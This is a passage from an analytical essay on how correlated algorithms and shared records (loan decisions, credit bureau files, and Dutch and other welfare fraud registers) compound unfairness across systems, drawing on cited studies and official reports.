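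High correlation alone does not produce a gap. If the two lenders used the same model and it satisfied equal opportunity, the correlation would be 1 in both groups and the market would pass the test, even though half of each group could not borrow from either lender.

The gap is also smaller when lenders make fewer mistakes. If each lender wrongly rejects 20% of deserving borrowers, correlations of 0 and 1 produce a gap of 16 points, and correlations of 0.3 and 0.5 produce a gap of only 3.2 points. The largest possible gap at that error rate is 20 points, which would occur if the lenders rejected the same fifth of deserving borrowers in one group but never both rejected the same deserving borrower in the other.

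Some borrowers also gain from having a second offer. Gradwohl and colleagues value one offer at 1 and two offers at *k*, and show that the gap in average benefit is the original gap multiplied by |*k* − 2|. If a second offer adds nothing, *k* is 1 and the gap is unchanged. If it is worth as much as the first, *k* is 2 and the gap disappears, because both groups receive 100 offers in total. If *k* is above 2, group B benefits more on average. *k* might be that high for a business that needs both loans to buy a building and has little use for just one. For someone who needs one car loan, *k* is probably close to 1.

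### More lenders and fewer applications

Adding lenders can widen the gap. Suppose *n* lenders each have the same false negative rate, β, and their decisions are unrelated in one group and identical in the other. The gap is then β − β<sup>*n*</sup>, because each new lender approves some deserving borrowers in the first group whom the others rejected, but none in the second. If each lender rejects half of the deserving borrowers, the gap is 25 percentage points with two lenders, 37.5 with three and about 47 with five.

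Ray, Padmanabhan and Bouayad (2023), in *Systemic Fairness*, had found the opposite in a simulation of 1,000 borrowers, where a second lender narrowed the gap. In that simulation, members of the protected group were less likely to repay on average, and a lender working alone approved a smaller share of that group's good borrowers. A second lender gave those borrowers another chance, especially if it had a lower cutoff. Gradwohl and colleagues instead start with lenders that have no gap, so competition cannot make the market any fairer than a single lender already is.

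The groups may also apply to different numbers of lenders. Suppose two lenders each wrongly reject 20% of deserving borrowers, independently of one another. If 80% of group A and 30% of group B apply to both, and everyone else applies to one, 92.8% of deserving borrowers in group A get an offer, compared with 84.8% in group B. Gradwohl and colleagues show that if each lender approves a share β of deserving borrowers, the gap is β(1 − β) times the difference between the shares of each group that both lenders consider.

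Ray and colleagues saw the same effect in a larger simulation with 20 lenders. The gap widened when members of the protected group applied to three lenders at random while everyone else applied to all 20. It narrowed when members of the protected group picked their three from the half of the lenders with lower cutoffs. People may have good reason to apply to only a few lenders, since a credit check can lower their credit score.

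### When correcting a lender makes the market less fair

Making one lender fairer can make the market less fair. Suppose Lender 1 approves 50% of the creditworthy people in group A and 75% of those in group B, while Lender 2 approves 50% of each. In group A, the lenders' decisions are independent, so 75% of creditworthy people get at least one offer. In group B, Lender 1 approves everyone Lender 2 approves, plus another 25% of the group's creditworthy people, so 75% also get at least one offer. The market is fair, even though Lender 1 fails a fairness test when evaluated alone.

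Lender 1 could pass by cutting its approvals in group B to 50%. If it drops the people whom Lender 2 had already refused, only 50% of group B can borrow, which gives the market in the opening example. Lender 1 could instead raise its approvals in group A to 75% by accepting a random half of the applicants it had been rejecting there. Then 87.5% of group A would have an offer, compared with 75% of group B, but nobody would have lost a loan.

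Gradwohl and colleagues constructed cases of this kind, in which the market has no gap until the lenders correct their models. They also looked for the effect in data from Lending Club, an online lending company. They divided borrowers by mortgage status, not by race or sex, and adjusted competing classifiers so that each satisfied equal opportunity. In many cases the adjustment widened the gap in the market, often by a large factor.

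A gap can grow by a large factor and still do little harm, as when it goes from 0.2 points to 1 point. The experiments are good evidence that the problem can arise with realistic loan data, not only in specially chosen examples. They can't show how often it affects racial groups in a real market, because the competing lenders were classifiers the researchers built. In the model, lenders are also allowed to consider a borrower's group, which US law generally forbids for race and sex.

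### Equal averages and unequal chances

A gap between groups can appear across the market even if lenders decide independently. *Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018) describes two groups whose average chance of acceptance is 75%. In the first, everyone has a 75% chance. In the second, half have a 50% chance and half are certain to be accepted. If everyone applies twice, with the same chance each time and independent decisions, 93.75% of the first group are accepted at least once, but only 87.5% of the second.

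In Gradwohl's terms, the correlation is zero in the first group and one-third in the second, which produces the gap of 6.25 points. The second group's results are correlated because everyone rejected had the lower chance of approval, just as hard recordings can make unrelated speech systems fail together. An evaluator who finds a gap in a loan market therefore can't conclude that the lenders share software or data.

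Dwork and Ilvento doubt that this gap is unfair. They favour individual fairness, which requires similar people to have similar chances. By that standard the second application helps, because it narrows the gap between people with a 50% chance on each application and those with a 75% chance from 25 points to 18.75. To close the gap between the groups, a lender would have to ignore real differences between applicants. This is a good defence if the lower chances reflect real differences in qualification, but it is less convincing if they arise only because lenders know too little about those applicants.

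Individual fairness can also fail when people apply more than once. Suppose it allows two similar students' chances to differ by at most 10 points, and every college gives one a 10% chance and the other a 20% chance. After two applications, their chances of at least one place are 19% and 36%, a difference of 17 points. After ten, they are 65% and 89%. The difference shrinks with enough applications, because both students will almost certainly get in somewhere, but few students apply to 50 colleges. Dwork and Ilvento prove that the standard still holds if each college judges applicants independently and gives each at least a 50% chance.

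They also consider systems with different purposes. Suppose an employer and a seller of household goods both bid for the only advertising space on a web page. The employer bids equally for qualified men and women, but the seller bids more for new mothers, so fewer women see the job. If the employer then bids more for all women, it may reach enough women without children that men and women see the job at equal rates overall, but the seller may still outbid it for new mothers. Randomly choosing which advertiser gets the space before either selects its audience would avoid this, although fewer people would see an advertisement.

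### Similar models and higher prices

Correlated models can also make people who do get served pay more. *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing* (Jo, Creel and colleagues, 2025) studies two firms that sell the same product and use algorithms to decide which customers to offer a discount. If one firm wrongly decides that a customer will pay full price, the customer can get the discount from the other, unless its algorithm has made the same mistake.

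Suppose the product costs each firm $20 and sells for $50, or $30 with the discount. Half of the customers would pay $50, and the rest would pay only $30. Each algorithm correctly classifies 80% of each group. When the firms offer different prices, 90% of the customers who would pay $50 choose the lower one.

| | Independent errors | Identical predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Customers willing to pay $50 who do so | 67% | 80% |
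| Customers willing to pay only $30 who can't buy | 4% | 20% |
| Each firm's average profit per customer | $8.26 | $8.50 |

Identical predictions make the first kind of customer pay more and leave more of the second kind with nothing. Jo and colleagues prove that, in their model, greater correlation makes consumers worse off whenever both firms do best by following their algorithms' predictions. The firms gain from correlation only if customers are sensitive enough to price. In this example, they gain if fewer than 25% of the customers who could pay $50 would take the higher of two prices.

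Firms may even prefer a less accurate model. In one case Jo and colleagues calculate, both firms earn more from identical models that are 60% accurate than from independent ones that are 72% accurate. But if both already use the more accurate models, neither gains by switching alone, so the theorem does not imply that they will end up with the less accurate ones. Jo and colleagues suggest that courts could treat the deliberate choice of a less accurate model as possible evidence of collusion.

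Two simulated firms also used 2018 census data to predict which Californians earned more than $50,000 a year. The prices and purchases were simulated too. The firms could choose random forests, which were more accurate, or logistic regression, a simpler method whose errors were more alike. When customers were sensitive to price and the full price was high compared with the discount, the firms earned more if both chose the simpler method.

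Evidence from real shops is more favorable to pricing software in general. PYMNTS's *AI Pricing Isn't the Enemy Consumers Think It Is* reports a study of nearly 2,400 product searches on Amazon, which found that prices fell where algorithmic pricing was widespread and shoppers considered few options. That study did not test whether similar predictions about individual customers raise prices, so it does not contradict Jo and colleagues.

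### What loan records would have to contain

Nobody has measured how much larger the gap between groups is across a real loan market than at its individual lenders. To measure this, researchers would need to know which lenders each person applied to, what each lender decided, which group the person belonged to and whether they would have repaid. US mortgage lenders report most applications to regulators, including the applicant's race and the decision. But the public records do not identify applicants, so researchers cannot readily tell which applications came from the same person.

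Lenders are unlikely to fill this gap on their own. *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), which draws on interviews with 35 people in the US financial industry, including engineers, lawyers and regulators, concludes that the design of fair lending rules has shaped how institutions test for discrimination. If the rules cover only a lender's own decisions, its staff have little reason to study what happened to applicants at other lenders.

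Without linking applications across lenders, a regulator could still learn something about who goes unserved by counting each lender's customers instead of its approvals. Thibodeau, Nekoei and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Profit and Fairness in Risk-Based Pricing Markets*, prove that if the shares of each group that a firm serves differ by at most ε for each of *n* firms, the shares of each group that no firm serves differ by at most *n* × ε. In their model each customer chooses only one firm, so the firms' shares can be added together, whereas approvals can overlap because several firms can approve the same person.

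In the opening example, suppose everyone with an offer borrows, and people with two offers split evenly between the lenders. Each lender then serves 37.5% of group A's creditworthy applicants and 25% of group B's, and the two 12.5-point gaps add up to the full 25. Checking each lender separately can reveal this only if the regulator compares the lender's customers with everyone in the market, including people who never applied to that lender. The check also becomes less useful as the number of lenders grows, since 20 lenders that each stay within one point could still leave a 20-point gap between the groups.

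Neither approach reveals who would have repaid. If one lender refuses a borrower and another accepts, the second lender's records can show that the first was wrong. There is no such record for people whom every lender refused, the people researchers most need to know about. Lenders could lend to a random sample of the applicants they would normally reject, as Bana proposed for employers, but if they didn't share their results, nobody would know which of those borrowers every other lender had refused.

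## How one credit file affects many decisions

Many lenders send their records of who repaid to three large credit bureaus, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, even if they don't share their decisions with one another. Each bureau keeps files on borrowers and sells reports from them, so one lender's entry can affect decisions at many other companies.

### From a loan payment to a score

The Congressional Research Service's *Consumer and Credit Reporting, Scoring, and Related Policy Issues* (2024) describes how payment records become credit scores. A lender sends an account's payment history to a bureau, which matches it to a person's file using details such as name, birth date and Social Security number. A scoring company such as FICO or VantageScore then calculates a score from the file. Standard credit scores rank people by the risk that they will fall at least 90 days behind on a debt within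 two years. The file contains nothing about a person's income, savings or race.

Lenders use credit files and scores to approve loans, insurers use them to set premiums, and some landlords and employers use them to screen applicants. Other landlords and employers buy tenant or background reports from specialised agencies, which hold different records, so these decisions do not all depend on the same file.

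Suppose a credit bureau records one person's default in the file of someone else with the same name. A lender may then refuse the second person a loan, an insurer may charge them more, and a landlord may choose another tenant, even though each processed the file correctly. The game results that pymetrics stores for job applicants could similarly affect one person's applications to several employers.

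Testing the lender's model would not reveal the problem. Imagine 1,000 applicants whose files all show a recent default and otherwise look alike. For 950 of them the entry is true, and 40% of these people will default again. The other 50 have a stranger's default in their file, and only two of them will default. In total, 382 will default, so a model that gives every applicant a 38% risk is accurate. An auditor who compares the model's predictions with what happened will find nothing wrong, yet 48 reliable borrowers look like poor risks to every lender that buys their files.

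A gap in the file can do similar damage. Someone who has paid rent on time for ten years gets no benefit from it if the landlord never reported the payments.

### How often errors change a decision

The best official figures on credit report errors are old. For a 2012 study, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had consumers check their reports from all three bureaus and dispute any mistakes. FICO then rescored the reports to measure how much the errors had affected credit scores. The table combines results from the FTC and the Congressional Research Service.

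| Result | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Found an error that might affect their score | 26% |
| Had an error corrected after disputing it | 20% |
| Had a score rise after the correction | 13% |
| Moved to a better risk bracket | 5.2% |

The first figure is five times the last, so quoting only one can make credit files look either terrible or fairly reliable. The last comes closest to measuring errors that change a decision, since a better bracket makes cheaper credit more likely, but it does not count refused loans, let alone lost jobs or apartments. The participants were 1,001 volunteers, according to the law firm Hunton's *FTC study reports on inaccuracies in consumer credit reports*, and they had help finding mistakes. The FTC called its follow-up its final study of the subject, though the Congressional Research Service cites a 2021 Consumer Reports survey with similar results.

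Removing a bad entry from a credit file does not always improve a person's access to credit. In 2017, the bureaus adopted stricter standards for matching public records to people, which led them to delete all civil judgments and almost half of tax liens from their files. Access to credit hardly changed, because many of those affected had other bad entries.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which supervises the credit bureaus, received 5.8 million complaints about credit and consumer reporting in 2025, according to its *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026). In 2019, it received about 352,000 complaints about all financial products combined. The most common problem in the 2025 complaints was incorrect information, and some people said they had lost jobs and apartments because of errors.

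But these complaints cannot be converted into an error rate. One person can complain about four companies at once, and the CFPB attributes part of the increase to credit repair firms, advice on social media and AI tools. Companies reported correcting something or giving other non-monetary relief in 40% of cases, but that share depends on their policies as well as the facts. ProPublica (2026) found that by October 2025 TransUnion was granting relief about half as often as before that summer.

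The bureaus' records of disputes are also unclear. In the CFPB's *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2025), around 90% of people complaining about errors or investigations said they had already raised the problem with the bureau. Equifax confirmed the earlier contact for about 37% of complaints and TransUnion for about 30%, while Experian's figure was as high as the consumers'. The Utah Legislature's *Comparison of Accuracy Studies of Credit Reports* quotes an older CFPB estimate that 1.3% to 3.9% of people with active credit had disputed an item. That is far below the 26% who found a possible error when the FTC asked them to look, so many errors probably go undisputed.

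### Scores that are less accurate for some groups

A credit file that contains too little can mislead lenders even when every entry is true. In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) measured how well a widely used credit score, VantageScore 3.0, predicted default for different groups of mortgage applicants. They used anonymised TransUnion files on 50 million people from 2009 to 2017, linked to property records and marketing data. They inferred race and ethnicity from names and addresses, and classed the quarter of applicants with the lowest estimated incomes as low-income.

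Because rejected applicants have no mortgage to default on, Blattner and Nelson checked whether each applicant fell at least 90 days behind on a credit card, car loan or home-equity loan in the two years after applying. This is an imperfect substitute, since only 42% of approved applicants who fell behind on one of those debts also fell behind on the mortgage.

Their main measure of accuracy is the AUC, the chance that the score ranks a randomly chosen person who will repay above a randomly chosen person who will default. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin, and 1 is perfect. The AUC was 0.805 for minority applicants, 7% lower than the 0.863 for other applicants. For low-income applicants it was 0.787, 9% lower than the 0.868 for higher-income applicants. So among minority applicants, the score ranked the person who would default higher in about 20% of such pairs, compared with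 14% among other applicants.

A less accurate score makes it harder for good borrowers to stand out. In Blattner and Nelson's model, the lender takes a weighted average of what an applicant's file suggests and what is typical of the applicant's group, giving the file more weight when its information is better. Suppose the lender requires an estimate of at least 70 out of 100, the group's average is 50, and one applicant's file suggests 80. If the file gets three-quarters of the weight, the estimate is 72.5 and the applicant gets the loan. If it gets only half, the estimate is 65 and the lender rejects the applicant. Other lenders using the same thin file will probably reject the applicant too.

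One possible cause is that a single formula must fit everybody, because US law bars scoring companies from using race. Blattner and Nelson tested this by training their own models on about 365,000 applicants, first on everyone together and then on each group separately. With their most accurate method, the gap between minority and other applicants was 0.047 with the common model and 0.048 with the separate ones. For low-income applicants, separate models narrowed the gap only from 0.077 to 0.074. Separate models had little to add because much the same factors predicted default in every group.

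The contents of the files mattered more. The score's AUC was 0.72 for people with one or two accounts and 0.85 for those with ten to fourteen, and minority applicants were about twice as likely as others to have only one or two. Differences in the length of files, the mix of accounts and past defaults explained roughly half of the accuracy gap. The rest was concentrated among people with no past defaults, and adding payday-loan records did not reduce it. Blattner and Nelson suspect that less stable incomes make some people's first default harder to predict.

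Blattner and Nelson then simulated a mortgage market in which scores were equally precise for every group. Approvals of minority applicants rose from 37.4% to 45.4%, compared with 54.5% for other applicants, which closed about half of the gap. Nearly half of this gain came from fewer mistaken rejections. Approvals of low-income applicants rose only from 35.7% to 36.5%, compared with 53.5% for people with higher incomes. For low-income applicants, more precise scores mainly prevented mistaken approvals. They advise more caution about the low-income estimates.

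Richer files alone would probably narrow the gap in approvals by less than half. The simulation halved the gap by removing the whole difference in precision, but the contents of the files explained only about half of the difference in accuracy.

In the simulation, information from outside the file also kept the gap in mistaken rejections between minority and other applicants smaller. The gap grew from 6.5 to 10.2 percentage points when lenders relied on the score alone.

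### Whether a better model would help

In *Credit Scores*, Albanesi and Vamossy (2024) are more hopeful about better models. They used Experian files from a national panel of a million households. Their model combined a neural network with a second machine learning method and used only the kinds of information that scoring companies may legally use. Its advantage over a standard credit score was greatest for young, low-income and minority borrowers. The table compares the gaps in AUC from the two studies.

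| Groups compared | Gap with an existing score | Gap with the researchers' own model |
|---|---|---|
| Blattner and Nelson: minority and other applicants | 0.055 | 0.047 |
| Blattner and Nelson: low and higher incomes | 0.086 | 0.077 |
| Albanesi and Vamossy: minority and other borrowers | 0.062 | 0.029 |
| Albanesi and Vamossy: low and higher incomes | 0.132 | 0.053 |

The studies disagree less than this suggests, and their dispute is over whether a better model helps disadvantaged borrowers more than others. Albanesi and Vamossy also found that the same factors mattered about equally in each group, which is why tailoring models to each group does so little. Blattner and Nelson's best common model raised the AUC for minority applicants from the existing score's 0.774 to 0.840, but accuracy improved almost as much for everyone else, so the gap stayed nearly the same.

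Whether a new credit model helps minority borrowers may depend on who is in the data. Blattner and Nelson studied people applying for mortgages, while Albanesi and Vamossy studied people with credit files in general, including many with short or troubled histories, on whom their model did especially well. In their full sample, the new model moved minority borrowers up about one percentile relative to other borrowers. Among only the people they could match to mortgage records, it moved minority borrowers down by about one.

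Race was also measured differently. In their full sample, Albanesi and Vamossy classed people as minority if they lived in a ZIP code where most residents were Black or Hispanic, so that result is partly about neighbourhoods. The mortgage records gave each borrower's own race.

If Albanesi and Vamossy are right, some of the harm comes from the scores rather than the files, and an auditor could detect it by running a better model on the same records. Among people the existing score rated subprime, 48% of those their new model also rated subprime later defaulted, compared with 17% of those it moved up one bracket. Both groups had looked equally risky to lenders, although their files contained enough information to tell them apart.

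No model can do this for someone without a usable credit file. Albanesi and Vamossy cite a 2016 CFPB estimate that 11% of consumers had no credit score. Coverage may have improved since then. The Minneapolis Fed's *Why do some people pay loans on time?* reports a claim that VantageScore 4.0 covers 94% of US adults.

### Whether refusals make files worse

A thin file may also stay thin because it leads lenders to refuse loans. A person who is refused has no new repayments to add to the file as evidence of reliability, so the next lender has as little information as the last. Applying can lower the score slightly, although most scoring models count several applications for the same kind of loan within a few weeks as one.

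High interest rates could have a similar effect. A $10,000 loan repaid over five years costs about $193 a month at 6% interest and $254 at 18%. A borrower who can afford $193 a month but not $254 will default at the higher rate only because the lender expected trouble and charged more. The default will then go into the credit file, where it will look like evidence that the lender was right.

Good evidence supports parts of this loop. Albanesi and Vamossy found that, after adjusting for age and location, about 17% of subprime borrowers who had recently applied for a credit card opened one, compared with 34% of prime borrowers. Blattner and Nelson showed that credit scores are less accurate for people with few accounts.

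Research quoted in Public Citizen's *Study finds credit score changes affect default rate* provides the most direct evidence that a score can affect repayment. It used a regulatory change in March 2020 that gave different scores to borrowers with similar underlying risk. A score one standard deviation higher reduced defaults over the following year by 76%. This large effect was measured in the first year of the pandemic, so it may not apply in ordinary times. Still, it suggests that a mistake in a credit file can help cause the default it seemed to predict.

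The full loop remains a conjecture, which Blattner and Nelson raise but do not test. To test it, researchers would have to follow similar applicants, some approved and some refused more or less by chance, and compare their files years later. Part of the difference between groups may also begin before anyone applies for a loan. Nathaniel Hendren, an economist at MIT, and his co-authors linked credit records to census and tax data for more than 25 million Americans. Hendren told the Minneapolis Fed that they think differences in adult credit "have their roots in childhood."

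### What shared files make possible

Without shared files, many people would find it harder to borrow, because a bank would know only how its own customers have repaid. In the earlier example, a lender with no file would rate the applicant whose file pointed to 80 as average, a 50. Even the unreliable file raised the estimate to 65. Blattner and Nelson cite earlier research in which scores helped lenders judge new borrowers. A person's record at one lender can therefore help or hurt them at many others.

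Credit files are also less uniform than a single shared database, because lenders choose whether to report and to which bureaus, and the bureaus store the same debt in different ways. Scoring companies then weight the entries differently, so one person can have many scores.

The FTC's figures suggest that serious errors often affect only one bureau. According to the Utah Legislature's comparison, 2.2% of individual reports had an error that could change the price of credit, while 5.2% of people moved to a better bracket. If both figures use the same definition and each person had three reports, the affected people had such an error on about 1.3 reports on average. The average would have been three if every error had appeared at all three bureaus.

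A person with an error in one bureau's file may get a fairer decision from a lender that uses another bureau. This informal remedy is unreliable because applicants usually can't see which score a lender used until after the decision. It also fails if the lender that reported the error sent it to every bureau.

Sharing credit data could also help fill gaps in borrowers' files. Blattner told the Stanford Graduate School of Business that lenders could approve some people with relatively low scores and see who repays. If a lender reports these loans to the credit bureaus, other lenders can see each borrower's payments, but also any defaults.

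## How suspicion spreads between welfare agencies

Government agencies also share records about people, and some of those records contain only suspicions. An entry in a fraud register may mean only that an official or a computer program flagged a claim as unusual, whereas a credit file, even when wrong, records things that can be checked, such as a missed payment. If the next official to read the fraud entry treats it as proven fraud, someone can lose money without anyone having investigated.

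The Netherlands has examined its own systems at length because a scandal over childcare benefits brought down its government in January 2021. The tax office had falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud. Its benefits department, Toeslagen, handled benefits for rent, healthcare, childcare and the cost of raising children. It paid childcare benefit in advance and worked out the exact entitlement later, so a family could end up owing money.

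### The childcare benefits model

If a mother reported between April 2013 and November 2019 that she needed another day of childcare a week, a risk classification model would have scored her request. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) explains that the developers had compared past applications classed as correct with others classed as incorrect. The more a new application resembled the incorrect ones, the higher its score. An official then reviewed the highest-scoring cases by hand, but the model gave no reasons for its scores.

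One of the model's risk factors was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship. The government told Amnesty International that this did not count as using nationality as a risk factor. That is hard to accept, because citizenship could change an applicant's score.

If the mother's score was high, the department held back her payment until an official had dealt with the case. *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (Ministerie van Financiën, 2023), a letter from the Dutch finance ministry to parliament dated 1 June, reports that the model picked out more than 90,000 applications and changes from 2014 to 2019, 72% of them for rent benefit. Officials reduced the benefit in over two-thirds of these cases and raised it in almost 6,000.

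The accounting firm PwC investigated where the scores went. Its report, *Onderzoek gebruik risicoscores van het risicoclassificatiemodel* (2023), credits these checks with sparing more than 60,000 people a later demand for repayment. But a high rate of corrections would show that the model worked well only if officials corrected randomly chosen applications much less often. The ministry still planned to sample the files to see whether it could explain the reductions.

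About 2% of the applications that officials checked were followed by an entry in the tax office's fraud register. PwC could not tell whether the model's selection had led to those entries. Most people in the register were added in other ways.

### What a listing did

The register, FSV (Fraude Signalering Voorziening), was a database in which staff recorded suspicions. It made no predictions. *Up to 250,000 names were on tax office's fraud 'black list'* (DutchNews, 2021) reported an early estimate of its size, and the finance ministry later counted 267,233 people. Some had only asked a question or reported identity theft.

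PwC's *Onderzoek effecten FSV Toeslagen* (2021) looked at the 9,084 people whom the benefits department listed between 2014 and 2019. PwC read 450 files and scaled up the results, so the rounded figures below are estimates.

| What happened | People, out of 9,084 |
|---|---|
| Went on a supervision list, for 4.8 years on average | 4,343 |
| Went without a final decision on their benefits for over a year | 4,269 |
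| Waited over six months for a decision on a new claim or a change | 773 |
| Lost a benefit although nobody had established that it was unlawful | about 500 |
| Sent in evidence and never got a reply | about 500 |
| Stayed on the supervision list after the department had cleared them | about 400 |
| Lost a benefit on the day of listing, with no investigation | about 250 |

If the department listed the mother and put her under supervision, an official had to check every later change by hand. Otherwise, the system would have processed most changes automatically, with almost no delay.

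The department concluded that 64% of the people it listed had received money they were not entitled to and that 13% had claimed lawfully. PwC could not find an outcome for the rest. The 64% is poor evidence that the suspicions were sound, because it includes honest mistakes and because in about two-thirds of those cases the file contained no report explaining the decision. Many of the reports that did exist revised the original judgement in the person's favour.

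Suppose the department decided that the mother owed €24,000. Her file would then go to the tax office's collection department, which could agree to a payment plan based on what she could afford. But FSV had a tick box labelled "1x1". The benefits department used a tick to mean possible fraud, but the collection department took it to mean proven fraud and refused anyone with a tick a personal payment plan or a debt settlement. The mother would have had to repay the debt in at most 24 instalments of €1,000, whatever her income.

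The benefits department had ticked the box for 4,108 people, and about 1,000 of them were refused help with their debts. PwC thought the tick had probably caused several of these refusals but could not prove how many, because there may have been other reasons.

The tax office also had a rule that spread suspicion without any misunderstanding. According to the finance ministry's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* of 16 May 2023, until March 2020 a work instruction told staff to reject a request for debt settlement if the person owed more than €10,000 and had an FSV entry, a label of intent or gross negligence, or both. Officials often applied the intent or gross negligence label without checking anything. Amnesty International found that parents already marked as fraudsters received it by default if they had to repay more than €3,000.

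The harm could then reach an agency that had never seen the register. Dutch residents pay a premium towards their state pension along with their income tax. If the tax office refused someone a payment plan, the premium might go unpaid. The tax office would then report the person to the Social Insurance Bank, which pays state pensions and could reduce that person's. The ministry identified about 500 people whose files needed a closer look for this kind of harm, but warned that they may have had other reasons for not paying.

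### How many people the register harmed

The finance ministry concluded that the FSV register had affected 17,337 of the 267,233 people listed in it, or about 6.5%. It found no effect for roughly half. Another 113,000 had experienced something, such as a correction to a tax return, that the ministry thought could be explained without the register.

| Effect attributed to FSV | Cases |
|---|---|
| Intensive supervision for too long | 5,703 |
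| The same, with sensitive or criminal data on file | 4,870 |
| Refusal of a personal payment plan or debt remission | 3,837 |
| Refusal of a debt settlement | about 300 |

These numbers are far below some earlier estimates. In 2021, DutchNews reported a junior minister's estimate that the tax office had wrongly rejected up to 15,000 requests for debt restructuring. By 2023, the ministry estimated that automatic rejections might have affected about 4,500 people, including some with no connection to FSV. On reassessment or a new request, about 1,700 of the 4,500 received a refusal that the ministry considered justified.

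PwC's results look worse than the ministry's, since PwC expected only about 12% of the people it studied to have avoided any material effect. PwC studied people the benefits department had listed, and it included harm from how the department handled their cases. The ministry, which was judging its own tax office, looked at everyone in the register and counted only effects it could attribute to the register.

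### Whether one listing led to another check

A fraud register could do lasting damage if being listed made a person look riskier to the next system. There is direct evidence of this, but it concerns very few people. Businesses need a VAT number to charge the tax, and the tax office used a model to select which applications for one an official would review. The model selected nine people because they were in the fraud register FSV. Six got their number after the review, and three did not get one because they left questions unanswered. The ministry concluded that the selection had no consequences, although all nine had to go through a review because of an old suspicion.

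Notes about FSV also appeared in two other tax office systems, which benefits staff sometimes consulted. About 4,300 business owners or their relatives had notes there and had lost a benefit. The ministry examined a sample and concluded that the note might have contributed to the loss for about 40 people. For most of the 40, it found no documents that could show whether the note had contributed.

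PwC found that about 55,000 owners of small and medium-sized businesses were in the register and that being listed could make an inspection more likely, according to Nextens, a Dutch tax publisher. It is not established whether being listed also raised anyone's score in the childcare model.

There is less evidence that the contents of the FSV register harmed people at other agencies. Investigators found 300 messages, concerning 510 people, in which the tax office had passed on information about FSV. The organisations that received them reported no consequences for those people. But they were checking their own conduct, and the investigators had searched only shared mailboxes, so they would have missed anything officials said by telephone. Most of the documented spread took place between departments of the tax office.

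Those departments had plenty of opportunity, since about 4,500 employees could read FSV in its early years. PwC also found more than 25 copies of its data on a drive that the benefits department had described as clean. Officials had removed the entries of only 21 of the 9,084 people. Any register of individuals, even one built for auditing, could be misused in this way.

### From a claim form to a house search

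The childcare model's scores were used beyond the claims they were meant for. Lighthouse Reports' *The Algorithm Addiction* describes how journalists asked the city of Utrecht whether it used algorithms to predict welfare fraud. The documents they obtained led them to projects in dozens of low-income neighbourhoods, in which ministries, benefit agencies and local authorities pooled information to decide which homes to investigate. The benefits department had used the childcare model to propose addresses. In Zaandam, a mother of three whose home was flagged in one of these projects said that inspectors went through the family's laundry and asked whether her husband was having an affair.

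The finance ministry confirmed the link in a letter of June 2023. The department took part in 73 such projects and used risk scores to choose addresses in ten of them. It selected 454 addresses on other grounds and 107 at least partly because of a score. For 56 of the 107, the score was the only reason. At 11 of the 107 addresses, someone later had a benefit changed.

A team visited an address only if at least two agencies had selected it. How well this safeguard works depends on how independent the agencies' suspicions are. If two agencies each wrongly select 5% of addresses for unrelated reasons, both will select about one innocent address in 400. If both rely on the same faulty record, they could both select one in 20. Nobody has established which of the 107 addresses a second agency also picked, so it is unknown how many homes inspectors visited because of a score.

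The model was built to find mistakes on individual forms, but the benefits department also gave its scores to a team that looked for organised fraud. PwC found that the team had used the scores of more than 9,000 people in 41 preliminary analyses. In three of these, the scores of 139 people were part of the team's reason for opening an investigation.

PwC found no systematic sharing of the scores with other parts of the tax office or with outside agencies, and staff said they had refused outside requests. PwC could not rule out occasional sharing, because nobody had kept a record and it had not searched employees' personal mailboxes.

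### SyRI and the 2020 judgment

Lighthouse Reports called the neighbourhood projects a return of SyRI, which a Dutch court had stopped in February 2020. The childcare model kept supplying scores for the projects until July 2020. Unlike FSV, SyRI was designed to combine agencies' data. AlgorithmWatch's *How Dutch activists got an invasive fraud detection algorithm banned* (2020) describes the procedure. Two or more agencies asked the Ministry of Social Affairs to analyse a neighbourhood. The system replaced residents' names with codes, linked their records on matters such as work, housing, taxes, debts and benefits, and looked for unlikely combinations. The ministry removed cases it considered false alarms and sent the rest to the agencies, which had to investigate before penalising anyone.

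A person on benefits who uses very little water might be living with a partner elsewhere while claiming the higher rate for single people, but might also be frugal or have a broken meter. Neither the water bill nor the benefit claim would arouse suspicion alone, so testing each agency's records for errors would not reveal that combining them can cast suspicion on an innocent person.

In SyRI's first five years, five municipalities asked for an analysis, and only two of the projects went ahead. The newspaper De Volkskrant reported that no SyRI project had uncovered new fraud. Campaigners found that agencies had used SyRI mainly in poor neighbourhoods.

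The court in The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. It accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, but found too little transparency and too few safeguards. According to DutchNews' *Government's fraud algorithm SyRI breaks human rights, privacy law* (2020), the judges also saw a danger of discrimination and thought the secrecy made the system hard to monitor. The judgment is important for the privacy of everyone whose data an agency links, but it is not evidence that anyone wrongly lost a benefit because of SyRI.

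### Flags in Denmark and Michigan

An agency that receives a fraud flag does not have to accept it. In Denmark, a national data-mining unit refers possible benefit fraud cases to local authorities. Lighthouse Reports' *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023) found that Copenhagen selected only 13% of the unit's flagged cases for further investigation. This figure does not show whether the city chose the right cases.

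In Michigan, one agency's wrong fraud findings led to harm elsewhere. Between 2013 and 2015, the state's unemployment agency used software called MiDAS to decide whether claimants had committed fraud, often with no human involved. The agency later reviewed 22,427 of the automated findings and concluded that 93% were wrong. By then, the state had seized some claimants' tax refunds and taken money from others' wages to cover debts they did not owe.

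An employer that deducted the money was following a valid order, and its payroll records would have shown the correct amount. The mistake was in MiDAS, and anyone who had checked a small sample of its decisions would have found it without examining any other system. The Michigan case shows how far one bad system's errors can spread, but not that evaluators must look at several systems to discover them.

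### What an audit of one system could have found

Audits of single systems would also have caught much of the Dutch scandal. An auditor who examined the childcare model alone would have seen that it used citizenship. Rotterdam's welfare model, which Lighthouse Reports obtained and tested, would have failed an audit too. The city used it from 2017 to 2021 to rank about 30,000 benefit recipients, and investigated roughly the top 1,000 each year. The model discriminated by ethnicity, age, gender and parenthood, and experts said it did little better than picking people at random.

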